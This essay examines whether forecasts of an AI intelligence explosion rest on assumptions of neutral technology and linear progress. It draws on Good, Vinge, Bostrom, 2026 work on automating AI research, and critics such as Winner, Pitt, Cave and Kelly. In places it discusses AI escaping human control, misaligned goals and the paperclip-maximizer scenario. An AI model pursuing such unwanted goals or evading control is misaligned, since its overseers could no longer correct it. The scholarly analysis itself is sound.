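# Is Technological Progress Neutral and Linear? The Dispute over Predictions of an Intelligence Explosion

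## The prediction and the criticism

An intelligence explosion would be a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability caused by AI systems improving AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would be fast or slow.

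The idea of an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old. For much of that time, only a handful of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it. Now senior researchers at the companies that build AI write about it as a possibility for the next few years. Many of its critics come from the history, philosophy and sociology of technology, particularly from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology shape social arrangements and are shaped by them. These critics dispute the engineering less than two assumptions about history that they find behind the forecasts: that technology is neutral and that progress follows a straight line.

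### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the essentials of the prediction early. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the version that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the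 end of the twentieth century.

Good got the date wrong, but his argument does not assume that past progress was steady, fast, or bound to continue. Its weakness is that the claim that a machine "could design even better machines" leaves open how much better each generation would be and how long the next would take. If each step is sufficiently harder than the last, the improvements peter out. Most of the technical dispute since then has been about the size and speed of these improvements.

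Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the curve to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, best known through Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also made two claims that Good had not: the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and competition would make it unstoppable. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, because any country that banned such machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first.

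That sentence is conditional, and Vinge took the condition seriously enough to describe how things would look if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work, and people would own very powerful computers that never "wake up".

"Singularity" soon came to mean too many things. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compared the careful accounts. All of them involved acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but their estimates of the event's length ranged from a few hours to several decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already dropped the word. His *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with growth rates from the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming society and every 6.3 years in industrial society, and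 another step of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. But Bostrom does not base his argument on these figures, writing that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth".

Bostrom instead builds on an argument closer to Good's. The speed of improvement depends on how much effort goes into making a system smarter and how hard the system is to improve. After a point he calls crossover, the system supplies most of that effort itself, so each gain increases the effort available for the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, sets out the argument in ten steps but does not accept it. A commenter added that Bostrom's easy sources of sudden gain, such as a new human-level system reading the whole internet, would probably be used up before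 a system reached human level. The commenter was right about that example, since language models were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research.

### The present version

The version of the loop that forecasters now defend no longer requires Good's all-surpassing machine, only systems that are good at AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and this workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, co-wrote the paper, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

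They concentrate on software because a better program can feed back into research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the threshold for a software-driven explosion as the point at which this feedback loop is strong enough to speed up AI progress even if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stop growing.

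Chan and colleagues concede that feedback by itself is not unusual. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work of building its successor it does itself. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They name four kinds of friction that could hold the feedback loop back: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

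Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. But the interviewers had invited 182 people. Seven of the 25 participants came from a literature search on self-improvement and related topics, and ten came through the interviewers' contacts and earlier participants' suggestions. The results therefore show that people who have thought about the subject tend to worry about it, but not how common that worry is in the field.

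### How sudden, and sudden in what

"Sudden" has meant very different things. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast ones, which last minutes to days, moderate ones, which last months or years, and slow ones, which last decades or centuries; he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Chan and colleagues mean that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. In one of their calculations, which assumes full automation and no new obstacles, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold over about a year and a half. So in current forecasts "sudden" means months or a few years. An objection to machines that wake up overnight is a fair objection to parts of Vinge and to Bostrom's fast scenario, and it leaves the 2026 version alone. (A year and a half is still very quick by the standards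 of a legislature.)

The predicted jump could be in capability, meaning what the best systems can do, or in social effects, meaning changes in medicine, work, war or the economy. Vinge did not separate the two, writing that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid". Chan and colleagues do, and concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. The gap between capability and social effects can also differ between domains. AI might help to design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to recipients one at a time.

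Evidence that societies absorb inventions slowly therefore counts against a jump in social effects. It is only weak evidence against a jump in capability inside a few companies, unless slow absorption deprives those companies of money, data or something else the loop needs.

### What the critics found

The most systematic evidence for the criticism comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review in *AI and Ethics* of the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning scenarios in which AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. The researchers wanted to know what these scenarios take for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of peer-reviewed work, and found 233 papers. They had 188 after removing duplicates, 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers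 read each paper, using a shared coding sheet to record how the paper defines AI and its risks, how it handles time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it discusses.

Bareis and colleagues found that the papers' definitions tended to measure machines against people, often through games and benchmarks. Many papers also tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without explaining how software would acquire them. Bareis and colleagues also found many calculations of time and probability. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another puts the chance of a certain kind of catastrophe at about 0.05%. They think such numbers make speculation seem objective and turn authors into "experts".

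The third finding matters most here. The reviewers write, "Almost no contribution in the corpus does justice to mention any background conditions". The papers leave out who owns the data centres, where the chips come from, who pays, and what governments are doing. They present AI as a stand-alone autonomous agent whose capabilities keep rising as a matter of course. The reviewers read this as a sign of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. They found no paper that took competition between states over chips, a financial bubble or the concentration of AI infrastructure as a starting condition.

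David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity ignore resource constraints and falling research productivity. Leggett compares runaway AI to the corporate market system, which already pursues a single goal with more than human skill. Singler examines how stories of an AI apocalypse shape what people expect and how they see themselves.

The corpus limits how far this criticism reaches. The search terms were phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and none concerned takeoff, recursive self-improvement or the automation of research. The choice of databases narrowed the corpus further. Bareis and colleagues chose them because they expected strictly indexed work to be carefully argued, and they acknowledge that the databases miss some publications and apparently some scientific views. Much of the detailed modelling of takeoff appears in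 institute reports and forum posts, which these databases leave out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for instance, draws on reports from the research institute Forethought and on the takeoff forecast of the *AI 2027* scenario. Bareis and colleagues also note that unreviewed blogs, books and commentaries dominate the wider debate.

A paper's silence is also weaker evidence of what it assumes than an explicit statement would be. A paper that never mentions chip factories may assume that they don't matter, or it may hold them fixed to study something else, and anyone coding the papers will have trouble telling which. The claim of "almost no" is also made without a count.

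Still, part of the criticism applies to the newer work. Chan and colleagues do consider material conditions, discussing hardware, data and the commercial motives of AI companies at some length. But their four frictions are all technical or economic, and they don't include a war over chip supplies, a collapse in investment or a government order to stop, any of which could break the loop.

While Bareis and colleagues counted papers, Mark Fisher and John Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, examined the philosophy behind the debate. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they argue that the dispute over AI's future is fundamentally about how technology changes over time, which technical expertise can't settle. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and they divide each camp into strong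 and weak by its tolerance for uncertainty. Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as inevitable. Vinge is the founding example, and Ray Kurzweil, with his law of accelerating returns, is the most ambitious. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, call it probable. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the predicted path. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

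Fisher and Severini criticize the weak skeptics as harshly as they criticize anyone else. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fits S-curves, which level off, instead of Kurzweil's exponentials. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population; the American figure is now about 92%. Replacing exponentials with S-curves doesn't settle whether history follows curves at all.

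They reduce the dispute to three questions on which, in their view, every position must take a stand and none can offer scientific proof:

- Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will technological development accelerate, hold steady or stall?

Fisher and Severini offer a small model for the last of these three questions. In it, technology advances when innovations overcome bottlenecks, and both become harder to deal with as technology grows more complex. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If they grow at the same rate, the world stays in a steady state. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and the world heads for a singularity. A believer in transformation has to argue for an answer to each question, and a strong believer has to be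 certain of all three answers, which Fisher and Severini think takes something closer to faith than to science.

The scheme is useful but fits some of the people in it badly. Vinge, their model of a strong transformationalist, wrote out the conditions under which there would be no singularity. Bostrom chose not to rely on growth curves, but Fisher and Severini reply that he reintroduced them by using surveys of expert opinion. They point out that only 31% of those invited answered the more recent survey, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. That is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's dates for human-level AI, but his argument about what happens afterwards doesn't use the surveys.

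The question about non-biological intelligence has also become somewhat less important since January 2025. A research loop needs systems that do the research, whether or not they really understand it.

The three futures describe technology as a whole, while the 2026 forecast concerns one loop inside one industry. AI software could advance rapidly while farming, construction and drug trials remained in a steady state. That would hardly be a singularity in Fisher and Severini's terms, but it would be an intelligence explosion.

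### The criticism as an argument

Put as premises, the criticism runs like this:

1. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that technology is value-neutral.
2. They also assume that technological progress is linear.
3. Both assumptions are false.
4. So the forecasts lose their support.

Neither paper sets out the argument in this form, and each supplies only some of the material. Bareis and colleagues accuse the literature of treating AI as if it grew by itself, outside society. That is a kind of neutrality, but philosophers usually use the word for the view that tools carry no values of their own and only their uses are good or bad. Fisher and Severini raise the doubts about trajectory, but they use "linearly" for steady development without a runaway, which is the future that forecasters of an explosion reject. Someone who predicts that progress will accelerate sharply can't also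 assume that it is linear in that sense. If premise 2 is true, "linear" must mean something else in it.

The argument works only if "neutral" and "linear" each keep the same meaning from the premises to the conclusion. It also relies on the unstated premise that the forecasts depend on the assumptions being criticized, but people often believe things that their arguments never use. Each meaning of the two words therefore raises three questions: whether forecasters' writings show that they hold the assumption, whether it is false, and whether the forecast depends on it.

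Vinge's paper shows that a forecast can fail one test without failing the others. Its window from 2005 to 2030 depends on the steady hardware curve, and without the claim about competition, it supports only "it might", not "it will". The idea that a greater intelligence could speed up its own improvement depends on neither, and is no better or worse supported than when Good put it forward without any curve. A forecast that fails all three tests loses an argument in its favour, but the event could still happen for reasons the forecaster never gave.

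## Whether technology and intelligence are neutral

The value-neutrality thesis holds that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller illustrates it with a knife. Someone can use the same knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Engineers and the general public often take the thesis for granted. Philosophers of technology mostly reject it, and Heyndels finds few explicit defences of it. Joseph Pitt is the clear exception.

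### Pitt's challenge

Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, asks anyone who finds values in an artefact to point to them. On the drawings for a road bridge, an arrow gives the bridge's height, but this is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed, which nobody would call a moral value. The finished bridge consists of stone and paving. Miller reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that an artefact contains values in any interesting sense only if people can identify those values from the artefact, and the second is that they can't. The conclusion is that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially.

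Technology reflects values in a trivial sense, because the people who design it make value judgments. For example, engineers who could cast a concrete ceiling by an established method or a much cheaper new one have to decide how sure they want to be that the new one is safe. No technical fact settles that question, so the ceiling reflects how they weighed safety against cost. Pitt sees nothing special about technology here, because all human decisions reflect values.

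Pitt adds that people see different things in the same object. The football stadium at Virginia Tech stands for prestige to the university's president and for a possible career to the players, so if it contains values, it is unclear whose they are. Pitt also worries that blaming machines excuses people, since a person who shoots somebody chose to do it.

### Low bridges and hard tomatoes

In *Technology and History*, the historian Kranzberg (1986) stated the best-known denial of neutrality, which he called his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different places. For example, rich countries banned the insecticide DDT because it damaged food chains and they could afford substitutes. India kept using it, and in the 1950s and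 1960s its malaria cases fell from 100 million a year to 15,000.

A believer in neutrality can accept all of this, because the chemical was the same and only the circumstances differed. In Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), the historian Eric Schatzberg complains that Kranzberg's explanation amounts to little more than the idea that actions have unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as the claim that technology, as a form of human action, always has human values in it. That reading is stronger, but very close to what Pitt calls trivial.

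The political theorist Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gives the critics better support. By politics he means arrangements of power and authority, and he thinks artefacts can be political in two ways. Sometimes the design of a device settles a dispute within a community, and a different design would have settled it differently. Other technologies are inherently political because they require a certain kind of authority, or at least suit it much better than other kinds. Winner's plainest example is the atom bomb, which democracies and dictatorships alike have to keep under a strict chain of command. Solar power is a milder case, because its supporters argued only that small local systems suit a democratic society, not that they require one.

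One of his examples of political design comes from industry. In the 1880s the owner of the McCormick reaper works in Chicago was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. He spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then the union was gone.

The mechanical tomato harvester involved no such plan. Researchers at the University of California developed it and bred tomatoes that were tough enough to survive it but less tasty. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

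Winner's article opens with the example that made it famous, the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, supposedly had about 200 of them built too low for twelve-foot buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the public park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

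Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the evidence for the story consisted of two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and measured one with a yardstick. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Raising the bridges would have been expensive, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist". In a later reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), he said that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account, although the summary of his earlier article calls the story "counterfactual".

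Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who also doubted the story, measured the clearances of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, those on Moses's road were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. The eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, based on the figures in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*.

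The measurements weaken Joerges's explanations, since other parkways also excluded buses and their builders presumably cared about cost too. But the measurements don't show why Moses's bridges were lower, and the landscape architect in charge of the design said the reason was money. Because the motive remains uncertain, the tomato harvester is probably a better example against the neutrality thesis. Its price and size favoured big farms before any farmer decided how to use it, and the example doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

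Miller tries to turn such examples into a general answer to Pitt. He denies that values must be easy to see. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and they work partly because most passers-by never think about them. He then proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. As for triviality, Miller answers that values built into things last. A later government can repeal a discriminatory rule fairly easily, but making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would mean digging up much of it.

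The point about durability seems right, and it is the best reply to Pitt. Miller's test for identifying values is harder to use. He assumes for the sake of argument that the story about Moses is true, but if cost explains the height of the bridges, they fail his third condition. Even the bars on the bench might fail it, since they might help old people to stand up. The harvester fails too, because cheaper tomatoes are an obvious justification for its features. An artefact that fails the test may still embody a value, since Miller offers his conditions only as sufficient. The harvester did have a built-in tendency to favour some people over others, whatever its designers valued. If that counts as a value, the neutrality thesis is false for many technologies. If it doesn't, Pitt can keep his thesis, but he can no longer conclude from it that a design matters only once somebody uses it.

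Some forecasters of an intelligence explosion may believe that tools are neutral, but their writings give little sign of it. Good wrote in 1965 that his ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that a neutral tool would not need. Much of the recent writing on the subject concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not want. A system with bad goals of its own is not a neutral tool. A forecaster can therefore agree with Winner that people build values into machines, often without meaning to, and still expect an explosion, and many would say they are frightened for that reason.

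### Intelligence as a quantity

Forecasters seem more open to criticism about intelligence than about technology. Good, Vinge and Bostrom all describe intelligence as something a machine could have more of than a person, much as one engine has more horsepower than another. A critic can object that the word implies value judgments, or that no such quantity exists.

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Cave (2020) objects that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and traces how people have used it to justify power. Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. European writers later used similar claims to defend colonial conquest. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned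 it into a ranking of everybody. The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in 1923 to rank "races" by intelligence. His book contributed to much stricter immigration laws, though he later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

Cave takes no side on whether general intelligence is a sound scientific idea, and he grants that its misuse does not discredit all mental testing. But he argues that this history still influences the debate about AI. People who have long heard that the cleverest should rule will naturally imagine that a cleverer machine would rule them. He suggests that this helps explain why affluent white men have been the most vocal about superintelligence, since they have the most to lose if machines outrank them.

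It might, but Cave offers the connection as a line of enquiry and does not test it. Something can also be dangerous even if people fear it for a bad reason. His history does more to weaken the step from "more intelligent" to "in charge". That step needs an argument about how a machine would acquire money, allies or weapons. Forecasters who skip that argument may be relying on Aristotle without knowing it. The self-improvement loop comes before the step to being in charge and doesn't depend on it.

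In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. Bostrom drew it as a line with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. Kelly replies that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in the right order on such a line. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. For Kelly, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, each with its own range, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He also thinks designers always face trade-offs, so specialised minds will outperform one built to do everything. He expects a great variety of artificial minds that are strange to us but not superior.

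Some of Kelly's argument has aged badly. He wrote that he could find no evidence of AI's abilities growing exponentially, and that "no one entity will do all we do better". The second claim may still hold for a while, but a single language model now writes software, translates and proves theorems, often better than specialised programs built for one of those jobs. The trade-off between breadth and skill has turned out much weaker than he supposed.

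Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A runner who is faster than another at every distance is the better runner, even without a single scale of athletic ability. Good's definition uses the same kind of comparison. It requires a machine to far surpass people in all their intellectual activities, so the activities never need to be added up. Kelly's comparison with physical machines also weakens his argument, because the industrial revolution happened even though, as he says, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task.

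Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. This objection concerns what intelligence can achieve by itself, not whether it can be placed on a scale. It is strong against predictions that a superintelligence would cure ageing in a week, but weaker in fields where experiments run on computers, as most do in AI research.

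*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with tools. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake people in techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, which would leave human organisations able to control AI.

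The distinction usefully corrects a comparison that forecasters often make. To outdo humanity, a machine would have to match laboratories, libraries and supply chains, and a single clever person is a poor stand-in for those. The inference about time is less secure. If people's techne covers a wide range, a machine has further to travel from the bottom to the top, but the time this takes also depends on the machine's speed, which is the point in dispute. A person needs years to learn a trade, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes and give every copy the same tools. Anthropic's count of research work done with only high-level human supervision has risen steeply, which is hard to reconcile with slow progress through the techne of research. However, the count covers only Anthropic's own work, and a share of tasks is a crude measure of ability.

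### Whether goals come with ability

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This sounds like neutrality applied to minds. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may understand human morality perfectly well but has no motive to act on it.

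This is in one respect a neutrality claim, because it treats intelligence as an instrument that can serve any purpose, as a knife can. Some philosophers object to it for that reason, arguing that a mind that truly understood what was good would want to pursue it. The claim is only about what is possible, and it leaves open which goals the companies' training methods tend to produce.

For whole systems, however, the orthogonality thesis counts against neutrality. Miller remarks that a gun floating in empty space, with nobody to fire it or be hurt by it, carries no values. A machine with goals is different, because it can act on them without waiting for a user. Bostrom argues that its makers cannot rely on its intelligence to make those goals good, so whether they are good depends on what the makers build in. This view is closer to Winner's than to Pitt's. It also contradicts the idea, whose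 history Cave tells, that superior reason gives someone a right to rule, since a superior reasoner could have worthless aims.

The self-improvement loop depends even less on the orthogonality thesis than on tools being neutral. If the thesis were false and greater intelligence always brought better goals, AI systems could still improve AI, and the resulting explosion would be good rather than dangerous. However, a wise and well-meaning system might refuse to build its successor, in which case its values would stop the explosion.

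### Direction and speed

That possibility raises a more serious difficulty for forecasters, because historical cases suggest that values affect how fast technology advances as well as which machines people build. Kranzberg, drawing on the work of Thomas Hughes, compares the growth of electricity networks in three cities. In Chicago, a private company pursued economies of scale. In Berlin and London, municipal governments cared more about their own authority, and both cities fell behind in building economical networks. Kranzberg also describes a copper-cooled car engine that its inventor, Charles Kettering, considered a success. It never reached production, partly because it could not meet the company's demand for immediate profit. The McCormick works adopted an inferior machine because it suited the owner's politics.

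These examples concern the adoption of inventions more than the rate at which people invent, but they show that people's priorities can slow a technology or speed it up. Priorities matter more in AI research because, when AI is used to improve AI, the choice of what to work on partly determines how fast the technology improves. A funder who moves money from wheat to tomatoes changes which crop improves, while a company that moves money into automating its own research changes how fast everything else it makes can improve.

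That choice currently seems to favour the loop. AI companies want systems that write code because customers pay for them and the companies can use them in their own work, and the benchmarks they use to compare models favour skills that a computer can score quickly. Winner noticed a similar pattern in farming. Decades of research at American agricultural colleges had tended to favour big agricultural businesses, without anyone planning it, and the harvester was developed in that setting. If AI development has a comparable bias, the critics are right that it isn't neutral, but the bias would bring an explosion closer. A society that cared more about privacy, energy use or keeping people in charge might pay for different systems or forbid some of them, which could delay an explosion.

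So a forecast that leaves out such choices can be badly wrong about dates. It must assume something about what people will continue to want, even if nobody states the assumption. This assumption is weaker than value-neutrality, and a forecaster can defend it with evidence about budgets and laws. The claim that the loop could run if people chose to build it doesn't depend on this assumption.

Forecasters can also answer most of the objections about intelligence by saying that the loop needs only skill at AI research, such as designing experiments, running code and interpreting results. They don't need to rank the intelligence of different species. They also don't need a concept of intelligence free of its history, just as a company doesn't need a theory of human worth to hire engineers. This answer largely succeeds against Cave and Kelly, and it concedes very little, because research skill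 drives the loop anyway.

Focusing on skill at AI research does not fully answer Kelly's point, because AI research itself requires many abilities. A system might write excellent code and still be poor at judging which experiments are worth a month of computing time. Kelly would expect such unevenness, and if it persisted, the people who made those judgements would still determine how fast research advanced. Some forecasts also extend beyond AI research to machines that outdo people at diplomacy, surgery and farming. For that to happen, research skills would have to transfer to those fields, or the improved research would have to produce the necessary skills quickly. A forecaster who starts from research skill alone has to explain how one of these would happen.

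## Three meanings of linear progress

Someone who calls a forecast linear may be making any of three complaints. To a mathematician, the word suggests constant-rate progress, meaning equal gains in equal periods. Historians usually mean single-path progress, in which technology passes through a fixed sequence of stages that every society would eventually follow. In research policy, the word recalls the linear model of innovation, in which basic science leads to application, then product, then widespread use. These ideas are independent. A society could move along a single path quickly or slowly, and money spent according to the linear model could still produce discoveries at an irregular rate.

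People arguing about an intelligence explosion often confuse these meanings. A critic objects to linear thinking, meaning the assumption that technology follows a single path. The forecaster takes this as an objection to assuming a constant rate and responds with a graph of exponential growth. Each then thinks the other has missed something obvious. Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example, because he criticizes the assumption of a constant rate while describing progress as a single path on a very large scale.

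### From the laboratory to the market

Most accounts trace the linear model of innovation to Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War and argued for public funding of science in a 1945 report. Godin (2009), in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, found a 1928 version by Maurice Holland, who ran the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council. Holland's "research cycle" had seven steps: pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research, industrial application, standardisation and mass production. He arranged the history of electricity to fit this sequence. In his account, Volta discovered the current, Sturgeon applied it to an electromagnet, Faraday invented the dynamo, Siemens developed it for industry and Edison put it to use, and a modern industry worth $25 billion followed.

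Holland's division wanted more firms to build research laboratories, and he used the cycle to persuade them that research shortens the lag between a discovery and mass production. He was also an early technological forecaster. He thought there was "no surer method of forecasting industrial futures" than to study that lag, and he expected bankers to start asking firms about their research before granting a loan.

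The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the United States, later adopted a shorter version. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes the agency's second annual report, which describes a "technological sequence" that runs from basic research through applied research to development, with each stage depending on the one before.

Historians still disagree about whether anyone seriously believed in the linear model. Edgerton, in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, remarks that no academic would be "seen dead" advocating it, although it is embedded in histories of technology. People therefore end up "thinking in clichés and arguing against clichés". Godin's research shows that critics did not simply make the model up. But Holland had laboratories to promote and the Foundation had a budget to defend, so their public statements are poor evidence of what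 scholars thought. The scholar most likely to have believed it is W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who worked out a similar series of stages in the 1940s and 1950s, partly from the history of radio.

Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, argues that statistics helped the model persist. That seems plausible, since three columns headed basic research, applied research and development are easy to mistake for three stages. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some criticism of the model but objects that much of it depends on loose interpretations. The dispute continued in July 2026, when President Trump's science adviser declared that the model "no longer holds", according to *A better mythology for science?*, an essay on a new report from the White House's science office.

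The best-known alternative to the linear model comes from Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). They object that it has no feedback, whereas in practice engineers make mistakes or customers dislike the product, and someone has to change the design. Their own model puts design at the centre of innovation and science alongside it, for engineers to draw on at any stage. Someone with a technical problem first uses what colleagues know, then searches the literature, then asks experts, and pays for new research only if all of that fails. Kline and Rosenberg therefore think that "the notion that innovation is initiated by research is wrong most of the time".

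The bicycle is their neatest example. An expert in dynamics had recently tried and failed to analyse the stability of an ordinary bicycle with a rider, although people had been building and improving bicycles for a century. Influence also runs from technology back to science. Edison despised mathematicians but had to hire one to analyse the parallel circuits in his lighting system.

Their "chain-linked model" has five paths. The main one leads from a possible market through invention, detailed design and production to sales. Feedback returns along it from every later stage, including from users. Other links connect each stage to existing knowledge and, where that is not enough, to research. New research can also lead directly to an invention, and industry supplies science with instruments and tools.

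This last path matters most for an intelligence explosion, because recursive self-improvement is a case of it. In the linear model, products do not feed back into research, so a forecaster who really believed the model could not predict an explosion. Kline and Rosenberg's criticism therefore does not count against the feedback loop, and even gives it a respectable precedent. It does more damage to forecasts that go straight from a brilliant AI researcher to cured diseases and a transformed economy, as if use followed discovery automatically. It also raises the question of whether the loop gets the fast and accurate feedback that innovation depends on. An AI company can find out in seconds whether a program runs, but may need months to learn whether a new model is any good for its customers' work.

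### Kurzweil's chain of curves

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasts the "intuitive linear view", in which people expect change to continue at the rate they are used to, with his own "historical exponential view". He thinks even experts take the linear view, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. A Nobel laureate once told him on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they required a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected them in 25 years because the rate doubles every decade. An exact doubling every ten years would give about 30 years, but Kurzweil believes the doubling time is itself getting shorter. On the same reasoning, the twenty-first century would contain some 20,000 years of progress.

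So it is wrong to accuse Kurzweil, or anyone else who predicts an explosion, of assuming that technology improves by a constant amount each year. Some forecasts do make a related assumption, that it improves by a constant percentage. Such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, and Vinge extended a line of this kind to predict the progress of computer hardware. But an explosion requires the line to bend upwards, and extending a straight line gives no reason to expect that.

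Kurzweil explains the bend by treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies better methods for creating the next. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. Growth is roughly exponential at first, then slows and levels off when the method has exhausted its potential. By then a new paradigm is taking over, so successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

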